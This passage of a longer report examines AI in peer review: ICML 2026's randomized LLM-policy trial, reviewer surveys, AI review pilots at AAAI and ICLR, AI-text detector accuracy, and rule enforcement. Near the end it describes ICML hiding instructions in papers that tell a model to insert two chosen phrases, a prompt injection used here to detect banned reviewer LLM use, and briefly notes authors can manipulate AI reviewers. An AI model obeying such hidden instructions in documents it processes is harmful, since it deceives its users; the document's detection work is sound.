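In the first part, the organizers took the papers whose authors had allowed LLMs, randomly switched 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Because the selection was random, any systematic difference in the results should come from the policy.

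| Outcome | Switched to conservative | Stayed permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The acceptance rates differ by half a percentage point, and with this many papers a gap of two points could easily arise by chance. The difference in length of about 7% is too large to be chance. Area chairs also rated the permissive reviews slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell from 0.08 to 0.04. In an earlier experiment at another conference, people rated reviews more highly when researchers had padded them with useless text.

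This part of the trial probably understates any difference, because papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were banned from using LLMs. The second part avoided this problem by comparing reviews of the same paper. It randomly assigned reviewers who had accepted either policy, and whose papers all allowed LLMs, to the conservative policy (1,008 reviewers) or the permissive one (912). At least one reviewer from each group reviewed each of 940 papers.

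Permissive reviewers scored these papers 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a policy effect larger than about 0.07 points in either direction. Permissive reviews were again longer, by 199 characters, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews almost equally.

This is somewhat reassuring for ICML, because authors who let reviewers use LLMs probably had about the same chance of acceptance as authors who refused. But the trial does not show whether the right papers were accepted. If models led reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate as many others, the averages would not change.

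### The effect of the policy and the effect of the model

The trial's organizers randomized the policy on LLM use, not the use itself. Some reviewers used LLMs despite the ban, and others had permission but did not use them. The two groups therefore differed less in LLM use than their policies would suggest, which makes any effect of the models on reviewers' scores look smaller. For this reason, the trial does not establish that using an LLM makes no difference to a reviewer's scores.

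A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the policy changed scores only by changing how many reviewers used a model, then

$$\text{effect of LLM use} = \frac{\text{effect of policy}}{\text{share using LLMs if permissive} - \text{share using LLMs if conservative}}$$

The researchers had two ways to estimate the shares. They ran about 500 reviews from each randomized group through the Pangram detector, which classified 48.2% of the conservative reviews and 35.4% of the permissive ones as human-written. That is a gap of 12.8 percentage points. In the survey after the conference, 22.5% of conservative reviewers and 91.5% of permissive reviewers reported using an LLM, a gap of 69 points. Dividing both ends of the confidence interval by each gap gives very different answers:

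| Estimate of use | Gap between the groups | Range for the effect of LLM use on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 12.8 points | About −0.5 to 0.55 |
| Survey | 69 points | About −0.1 to 0.1 |

The trial nearly rules out an important average effect if we use the survey's gap. If we use the detector's gap instead, LLM use could raise or lower a score by half a point, which is enough to change many decisions on a six-point scale.

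These ranges are an illustration, not a result of the trial. The calculation assumes that nobody used a model because of the ban, and that the policy affected scores only by changing whether reviewers used a model. The second assumption would be false if, say, reviewers who resented the ban marked papers more harshly. The calculation also treats the gaps as exact, although the detector's gap could plausibly be as small as 7 points, which would widen the range to about one point either way. The survey's gap probably exaggerates the difference, because it includes reviewers who were not randomized, many of whom had chosen a policy that suited their habits. The ranges apply only to reviewers whose behaviour the policy changed, not to those who would use a model under any rule.

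The detector and the survey also miss different kinds of use. The detector misses much of the use under the permissive policy, because it cannot identify reviewers who asked a model questions about the paper and then wrote the review themselves. The survey probably misses use under the ban, because people had reason not to admit it. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled none of their human-written reviews as AI or mixed, although those reviews may have been in its training data. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain why the detector found AI text in half the reviews written under a ban. The true gap is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

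Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tried to measure the effect of use directly. They compared review scores within each of 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one review with signs of LLM text and one without. Scores were 0.24 points higher in the reviews with LLM text on ICLR's ten-point scale, or 0.34 points higher if the paper also contained LLM text. Scaled roughly to ICML's six points, these differences are 0.13 and 0.19, which fall inside the detector's range above but outside the survey's. So the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

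The ICLR comparison measures model use, which the trial did not, but it lacks the trial's random assignment. Reviewers who are short of time or new to the subject may both rely on a model and avoid harsh scores, in which case they would have been lenient without it. The extra leniency went mainly to weak papers and disappeared for strong ones. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers alone, it was more lenient still, by 1.6 points or more across ICLR submissions, so most reviewers who used models were evidently not just copying the model's score.

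A better test would randomly assign the help reviewers receive. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed one for 2026. For each paper, volunteers review without assistance, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and structured guidance. The conference supplies the model and records every exchange, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing what help the reviewers had. The logs should show whether reviewers asked for explanations or opinions, which a detector or policy label cannot show. However, volunteers may be more conscientious than other reviewers, and they could still use their own chatbot when they are supposed to work without one.

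### What reviewers did

The survey drew 1,486 responses from reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs in July 2026. Half of the reviewers had used an LLM. Of the 732 who said they were under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) had used one anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) had used one for something the policy explicitly forbade. The two groups had different rules to break, so the higher rate under the permissive policy does not mean that permission made people less honest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) concludes that a policy's label is no guide to how people actually reviewed.

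Both figures are probably too low. ICML did not survey the reviewers it had caught breaking the rules, and winners of its top reviewing award made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. The main review form also required reviewers to affirm that they had strictly followed their assigned policy, so most of those who admitted a breach had presumably signed a false statement. This suggests that a compulsory tick-box does little to ensure compliance when nobody can check it.

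Permissive reviewers often used models for tasks that the policy forbade or did not mention:

| Task | Status under the permissive policy | Reviewers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
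| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' replies | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Combining the views of several reviewers | Not mentioned | 4.5% |

A model can add far more when it expands a reviewer's notes than when it polishes the reviewer's prose. Saha and colleagues gave models the main points of real reviews, along with the papers, and asked for full reviews. The points averaged 163 words per review, and the models' reviews averaged 679. A reviewer who uses a model this way has to check about 500 words of reasons and examples that the model added.

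Reviewers who acknowledged that some of their own LLM use had been inappropriate mostly blamed their workload, lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One admitted having been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." The distinction between assistance and judgment is meant to prevent this, but it can happen even when a reviewer requests nothing forbidden. For example, a model that explains a method may describe it as "standard" or "unusual", and the reviewer may absorb that opinion along with the explanation.

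Of the reviewers who had not used an LLM and gave reasons, 62% mentioned following the policy. About a fifth distrusted the models' ability to review, and a similar share wanted to protect their independent judgment. Twelve percent objected to using machines for peer review no matter how capable they become.

ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, although their recommendations carry more weight than any single review. Of the 160 who responded, 75 had used one, mostly to polish their writing or to combine the reviewers' opinions. At ICLR, Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM text in up to 49% of area chairs' reports for 2025. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the report contained such text, enough to raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. The chairs were not randomly assigned to use LLMs, and a chair who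 had already decided to accept a paper may have been more willing to let a model write the explanation.

### Whose review it is

About three-quarters of the reviewers who used LLMs said that doing so saved time, and the same share said that it improved their reviews, although area chairs in the second part of the trial saw no improvement. About 69% of these reviewers felt no change in their ownership of the review, 20% felt more ownership and 11% felt less.

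In the survey, 83% of reviewers who had used a model were prepared to defend every substantive claim in their reviews, while the other 17% would hesitate over at least some claims. Reviewers who had worked without a model were not asked, and some of them would no doubt hesitate too. The 17% is still uncomfortable, because ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews.

Kim and colleagues identify two ideas of ownership in the respondents' comments. Some respondents consider a review theirs if the analysis came from them, others if they can personally defend every claim. The second standard seemed right for authors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, could answer for a proof they had not found. It also works for a particular criticism in a review. If a model flags a contradiction between a table and the text, and the reviewer checks and agrees, it hardly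 matters which of them found it first.

Using a model works less well for the verdict. An editor asks three people to review a paper because they will probably make different mistakes. If all three ask the same model how important the paper is and find its answer convincing, each can defend that opinion in good faith, but the editor has in effect received only one opinion. The origin of a judgment therefore matters more in a review than in a proof, and some respondents worried about losing the variety of views that reviewers bring.

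Respondents' views on acceptable uses were close to ICML's permissive policy. Reviewers and area chairs most often supported using models to edit text, understand papers and find related work. Far fewer supported using them to identify strengths and weaknesses or to assess originality and significance. At least 93% of each group, including reviewers who had not used a model themselves, would allow some use. Area chairs were less willing than reviewers to let models explain papers or check their correctness, but more willing to let them combine reviews, which is part of an area chair's job.

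Checking correctness is the task that most needs a clear rule, since two in five permissive reviewers used a model for it and the policy did not mention it. There is a good case for allowing it, because people are poor at finding errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. A reviewer can also confirm a specific error much more easily than a claim that the paper is unimportant. The danger is that when a model reports no errors, the reviewer has nothing specific to confirm and may stop looking.

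Reviewers can reduce this danger by forming their own evaluation before turning to a model, as several respondents advised and as in ICML's example. ICLR's rule could enforce that order for technical checks as well as for polishing if reviewers submitted their own assessment before asking a model to look for errors, then explained what they had changed. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could report, for instance, having used a model to help verify a particular theorem. An area chair would then know that only that theorem had received a second check.

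Respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any such limit. Of the 723 who discussed what to do if reviewers disobey, only 29 said that disobedience would change their preferred policy. Some of the 29 wanted a complete ban because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted to allow almost everything and judge only the quality of the review, because restrictions would burden only honest reviewers.

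Many reviewers asked for fewer papers to review, which no policy on LLMs provides. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026. The conference has tried to reward its best reviewers with free registration, but reciprocal reviewers cannot refuse to review without giving up their own submissions.

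## Reviews written by AI for journals and conferences

A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot is responsible for everything in the review. Some conferences now run the model themselves, which shifts that responsibility to the organizers, because they choose the model, write its instructions and decide who reads the output. They may also run it on thousands of papers, so a bad instruction can do far more damage than a careless reviewer could.

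The table lists the four ways a conference or journal can use AI, ordered by how much they influence whether a paper is accepted.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tool for authors | A draft, before the deadline | A private list of possible errors and improvements | The authors, who can ignore it |
| Feedback on human reviews | The paper and a reviewer's report | Suggestions to the reviewer | The reviewer |
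| Extra AI review | The anonymous paper | A labelled review without a score | The human reviewers and chairs |
| Recommendation on acceptance | The paper, perhaps with human reviews | A score or verdict | A chair, if one has time to read the paper |

### Checking tools for authors

Authors could run their papers once through Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before the deadlines for ICML 2026 and STOC 2026 (a leading conference on theoretical computer science). *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One AI agent divides the paper into segments and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other agents check each segment with access to the whole paper. A final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch papers or theorems that the other agents made up.

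Asking a model for many separate reviews would be less useful. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten problems in each review and has a 10% chance of including the fatal error. Ten reviews would give the author about 100 complaints to check, with a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten had missed the fatal error.

PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered surveys about it. About 12% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents reported that it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31% at ICML ran new experiments because of the feedback. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and some authors complained that PAT had wrongly declared a proof incorrect. More than 90% in each group would use it again. A false alarm does little harm to an experienced author, since nobody else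 sees it, but a less confident student might "correct" a sound proof.

NeurIPS offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool in spring 2026, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. Reviewers and chairs could not see the feedback, and authors were responsible for checking it. Google promised not to train on the papers and to delete them within a week of the programme's end. Each author could submit one paper, once. Those who waited until the last day or two risked a less thorough check, because Google could reduce the computing time for each paper when demand was high.

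Authors can dismiss a false criticism faster if they know exactly what it refers to. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that ties every comment to a particular sentence, equation, reference or line of code. In a study with junior researchers and 40 manuscripts, the system's feedback was easier to check than that of human reviewers or other AI systems.

### Feedback on human reviews: the ICLR 2025 trial

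*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ICLR used a language model to improve its reviewers' reports. The trial randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews checked, which selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews.

An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared it with the paper. The system could suggest making a vague comment specific or rewording an unprofessional remark, or point to a passage that already answered a question. It was not meant to propose new criticisms. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

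Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system withheld any feedback that failed automated checks twice, including one for merely repeating the review. Each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

In total, 18,946 reviews received feedback, and most of the other selected reviews did not need any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

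The 89% figure reflects the feedback at its best, because the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted about 18% of suggestions. Length may also have swayed the two researchers, since revised reviews were 80 words longer on average and people tend to rate padded reviews more highly.

The feedback probably made reviews clearer more often than it made them more accurate. The system rarely corrected a misunderstanding, because to do so it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

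ACL Rolling Review is trying out a similar tool called REVAS. It warns in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* that the tool may flag good reviews and pass poor ones. A flag alone is therefore not enough evidence for chairs to penalize a reviewer.

### An AI review for every paper: the AAAI-26 pilot

In autumn 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review an AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations. ICML later let authors refuse to have reviewers use models on their papers.

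Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages: the problem and main claims, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total, which OpenAI donated as computing credits. OpenAI also agreed not to store the papers.

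Before release, a second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or a revealed identity, and the organizers read the reviews it flagged rather than all of them. The second model was not given the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. The organizers also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

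A survey of authors, reviewers and chairs drew 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews and the rest human ones. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38 points) and made more technical errors (by 0.22). 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer.

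Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI review judged novelty and significance poorly.

About 14% of the reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. A review without a score can therefore still affect the decision, and its influence is hard to trace if people read it before forming their own view. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, where reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own.

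### Finding errors and judging worth

Models have become good at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 manuscripts with known errors, and the best result at the time was 21%. Jayaram and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 proof and equation errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to the model found 16 of them, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26. In one paper, the single request missed a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

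Some of the gain since 2025 comes from easier material and more generous marking, in which an equivalent description of the error earned credit. The comparison also counted only errors found, not false alarms.

Biswas and colleagues tested a wider range of faults by having a model plant 783 of them in published papers. Reviews generated with a single prompt caught 43% of the faults, and the AAAI system's reviews caught 64%. The system caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its significance stage had caught 53% of the latter, so the system left some out when it wrote the final review. Since a model planted the faults, these rates may not hold for mistakes that people make.

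Models do much worse at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included only pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

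The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by repeatedly drawing one other researcher's score for each proposal and checking whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom scored more harshly. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

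With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Their low scores on so few pairs could be bad luck, but doing well on general agent tests does not seem to guarantee good judgment of proposals.

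Finding errors in a paper differs from judging its worth because worth mostly cannot be checked. If a model notices that the analysis in the blood-pressure trial covers 180 patients instead of 200, anyone can confirm this in a minute. To judge whether the trial was worth running, the model would need to know which patients existing drugs don't help, what rival groups are about to publish and what doctors will need in five years, much of which is not written down anywhere.

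Expert opinion is also the only answer key for training or testing a model. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions, and its labels are reviewers' scores for soundness. Expert opinion is an unreliable standard, since the estimated agreement among researchers in the TASTE study was only 53% before they talked to each other.

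### Leniency, bias and shared blind spots

The conferences described here leave acceptance decisions to people, so evidence on AI verdicts comes from experiments on old papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference, following its reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, whereas the conference had accepted less than a quarter.

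A conference could correct for leniency by ranking the papers and taking the top quarter, but only if the ranking is sound. A model that recommends accepting nearly everything may hardly distinguish a good paper from a brilliant one. Verma links the leniency to training that rewards tolerance and kindness, which are good qualities in a chatbot but can make a reviewer too soft.

Models can also be biased by factors unrelated to quality. In a test by Leysen and colleagues, AI reviewers penalized honest disclosure.

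Human reviewers have biases too, but their biases differ. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and miss it independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight, whereas three reports from the same model may all miss it every time. AAAI's system also reviewed all 22,977 papers under the same instructions, which included disregarding preprints when judging originality. AI researchers often publish new work first as preprints, so in any of those papers the system could mistake an idea already well known from preprints for a new one. If the system misread a common type of table in 1% of papers, about 230 groups of authors would face the same false criticism.

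Another problem with using AI reviewers to vet research is that authors can manipulate them (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*).

### Should journals and conferences use AI reviews?

The main argument for AI reviews is that there are too few human reviewers. AAAI-26 needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in a management journal, argues that journals nearing the limit of what their reviewers can handle must either accept longer delays or lower their standards. Scalene (2025), a newsletter on peer review, says that nobody should have to wait five months for an editor's decision. Many reviewers already use models in secret, whereas everyone at least knows that a model wrote an official AI review.

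AI reviews might also make decisions more consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Using a single model would hold every paper to the same standard, which helps only if the standard is good.

Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would tailor their papers to the model and that researchers would lose the skill of reviewing. Others thought that AI reviews undermined the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers, who were divided over whether conferences should produce official AI reviews. An AI company that donates the model that writes the reviews also has a conflict of interest, because many papers at these conferences evaluate its products or its rivals'.

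On present evidence, conferences should use models to look for errors and let people judge a paper's importance. The journal editor Perlis suggests a similar division in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor's Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), with people deciding whether the work is innovative and AI doing routine checks, such as whether a team followed its analysis plan. The blood-pressure trial would have failed a check against its analysis plan.

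### Who should hear an author's appeal

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) addresses who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful. Its answer is that humans make all the decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. This makes people responsible for the decision, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for a false criticism that is politely worded.

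Authors could reply to the AI review as they would to a human one. The system did not revise its review in response, but the human reviewers could take the reply into account. Authors could also report serious problems in a comment visible only to senior committee members and those above them. Only authors whose papers survived the first phase could reply before the decision, so a false claim that a proof was wrong could have contributed to a paper's rejection before its authors could answer. Human reviewers' mistakes could also go unanswered in this way, but the AI system wrote 22,977 reviews, far more than any human reviewer. The 2027 conference also limits replies to papers that survive the first phase.

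An appeal should go to a senior person who can reverse the decision and who did not rely on the AI review. At a conference this could be an area chair responsible for other papers, and at a journal an editor who did not handle the manuscript. The company that supplied the model can help explain a fault but has no standing to judge the paper, and a second model might repeat the first one's mistake.

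The organizers could keep the number of appeals manageable by requiring authors to identify the false statement and the passage that disproves it. The person hearing the appeal would need the system's records, which AAAI kept for every stage. If the authors are right, the organizers should search the other reviews for the same mistake and reopen any rejection it may have influenced, even if the rejected paper's authors did not appeal.

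## Detecting and punishing breaches of the rules

An author who appeals against a false criticism has to point to the sentence that is wrong. A conference that accuses someone of breaking its AI rules should have equally specific evidence, but AI use rarely leaves evidence that specific. Organizers have relied on four kinds.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an AI-text detector | The wording resembles a model's | Some people write that way, or had a model polish their own text |
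| Hidden phrases in a review | A model processed the paper, and some of its output is in the review | Almost never by chance, but the phrases do not show what the reviewer wanted from the model |
| Fabricated reference | Nobody checked that the cited work exists | A translated title or an obscure source can look invented |
| Records of the work, such as drafts and logs | Who did what, and in what order | Honest people may not have kept any |

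### How accurate detectors are

Saha and colleagues tested five AI-text detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. People wrote 3,499 of these for conferences between 2013 and 2017, before modern language models existed. For the rest, a model wrote the review from the paper alone, expanded a person's main points into a review, or only polished the English of a review that a person had written. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI in the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

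| Detector | Model wrote the review from the paper | Person wrote it, model polished it | Person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The commercial tools Pangram and GPTZero detected nearly all the reviews that a model had written from the submitted paper. But many conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model, and about 3% of reviewers who did only that would be wrongly flagged. With Pangram, the risk ranged from 0.5% if they used GPT-5 to 5.5% if they used a Qwen model, a difference reviewers could not be expected to know about. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing.

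A total ban on language models is somewhat easier to enforce, because it also covers reviews that were only polished with one, so flagging them is no longer a mistake. Pangram would still miss most of these minor breaches, since it labelled about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human.

Saha and colleagues hoped that a detector would do better if it also had the paper under review. With the paper, Fast-DetectGPT caught slightly more of the reviews that a model had written from it (75.3%), but it also flagged 9.5% of the polished reviews.

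Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag hundreds of reviews at a large conference. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written reviews, and the organizers run it on 53,000 reviews, roughly the number that ICML 2026 received under its ban on LLMs. If people wrote all of them, the detector would wrongly flag 265.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how many reviewers cheat. If models wrote 1% of the reviews and the detector caught 90% of those, it would flag 477 reviews correctly and 262 wrongly, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. If models wrote 22.5% of the reviews, about 205 accusations would still be false, but they would make up only about one in 50.

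Detection errors also tend to fall on the same people. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that an average error rate hides the fact that a detector would misjudge a reviewer every time if their natural style resembles a model's. An area chair who saw five flagged reviews by one person would probably take them as strong evidence that the person used a model, but the detector might have misread the same style each time.

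In the best-known detector result about peer review, Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or about 16,000, were fully AI-generated. The word "fully" is doubtful, because when Saha and colleagues had models expand a person's main points into a review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results as AI and only 5.8% as mixed. The 21% therefore probably includes many reviews whose opinions came from the reviewer. It is better evidence that models composed a great deal of the text, since Pangram very rarely flags writing produced without a model.

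### Two ways to use a detector

In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to select papers with signs of heavy LLM use for area chairs to check. It would act only if a chair found concrete evidence of a breach, such as a false claim or an invented reference. It would also desk-reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it.

ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality, as they would if a review were suspiciously short. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in the reviewer pool.

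Requiring two detectors to agree helps less than it seems to, because a human writing style that one mistakes for AI is likely to mislead the other too. If their errors were independent and each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, both would flag only one in 10,000. The main safeguard is the judgement of the chair, who can also catch a bad review that no model wrote. However, a reviewer who did no work but submitted a plausible AI review would probably go unpunished.

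In June 2026, NeurIPS gave detector scores much more weight in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track allowed authors to use AI on the final text only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. NeurIPS had Pangram examine the submissions in passages of about 100 words, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%):

- 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages
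- 79 papers with at least 80% flagged, whose authors had also submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected
- 22 papers with at least 50% flagged, whose authors had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing

These authors could not normally appeal. Another 123 papers had between 80% and 90% of their passages flagged, and their authors had until 15 June to prove they had followed the policy.

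The chairs had first tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT appeared, and it never flagged half or more of a paper's text. They also tried a dozen uses of AI on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of the passages in which AI had done only what the policy permitted. But ten passages are too few to reveal an error rate of 3%.

Saha and colleagues consider whether their 3% error rate for polished reviews undermines these rejections. Their reviews were short, so the rate applies to a single passage, not a whole paper. If a paper had 20 passages and each had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, at least half would be falsely flagged in only about one in ten billion papers. But every passage has the same author, so a style that causes one false flag may cause many. The 2022 papers are the best evidence against this worry, because their many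 authors each had their own style and no paper got a high score. However, those authors did not have ChatGPT to polish their English, and the detectors make their errors on polished text.

### Records as proof of innocence

NeurIPS asked the 123 groups of authors for their papers' version histories. The groups had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final one. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits.

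The chairs argued that authors who use AI extensively should have to prove that they used it properly, because nobody else can tell responsible authors from careless ones. That is fair in principle, since only the authors have the drafts. But the track's policy had asked only for a statement about AI use, and authors who had repeatedly saved over a single file could not produce a version history afterwards. NeurIPS was willing to consider other evidence, and expects version histories to become standard. Conferences that want them should ask for them in the call for papers, before anyone starts to write.

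Good records can answer questions that no classifier can. In the blood-pressure trial, a log could show whether anybody opened the agent's code before the physician signed. ICLR's 2027 rule applies the same idea to reviews by requiring reviewers who use a model to submit their own original assessment. An author or reviewer could invent a record, but faking a history with consistent dates takes more work than falsely ticking a box, and it leaves no doubt about intent if someone exposes it.

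### ICML's hidden-phrase test

ICML found a way to get strong evidence that reviewers had used a language model without judging their writing style. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers compiled about 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper telling a model to use both phrases. A person checked every review that contained them, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

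The ICML organizers took action only against reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. They flagged and removed 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the organizers dropped them from the pool and deleted the rest of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organizers desk-rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions.

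ICML reports a chance of 1 in 10,000 that it falsely flagged even one review under the ban. The figure is so low because the organizers chose the phrases at random, without regard to what any reviewer would write. Suppose that an honest reviewer's text happens to contain $k$ of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that the first phrase drawn for the paper is one of them is $k/170{,}000$, and the chance that both are is about

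$$\left(\frac{k}{170{,}000}\right)^2$$

If every review contained seven of the phrases, the chance for one review would be about 1.7 in a billion. For 53,000 reviews, the total would be

$$53{,}000 \times \left(\frac{7}{170{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 0.00009$$

This illustration gives a result close to ICML's figure, but it assumes the number seven, which ICML did not publish. The result does not depend much on that number, because even with 70 phrases in every review, the chance of a single false match would stay below 1%. The hypothetical detector with a 0.5% error rate would wrongly flag up to 265 of the same reviews.

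Reviewers who write like a model may use more of the phrases than other people, but they cannot affect which two the organizers draw. Their next review is of a different paper with a different pair, so a chance match would not recur the way a detector's error does. Rao and colleagues tested their version of the method on more than 10,000 reviews and got no false positives.

The 1 in 10,000 figure covers only coincidence, not errors such as mixing up two files, which is another reason to have a person check each match. The phrases also do not show why a reviewer used a model, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. The reason made no difference under a total ban, but it would have mattered under the permissive policy, which let reviewers give the paper to a model for some purposes. The test flagged about 2.9% of reviews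 under that policy, and ICML penalized nobody for them.

The test misses many cases. According to Kim and colleagues, it flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, whereas 22.5% of the reviewers who answered the anonymous survey admitted using an LLM despite the ban. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts people, but if about 22.5% of the reviews involved an LLM, the test caught roughly one in 15 of them. So although a match is excellent evidence against a reviewer, the lack of one is almost no evidence of compliance.
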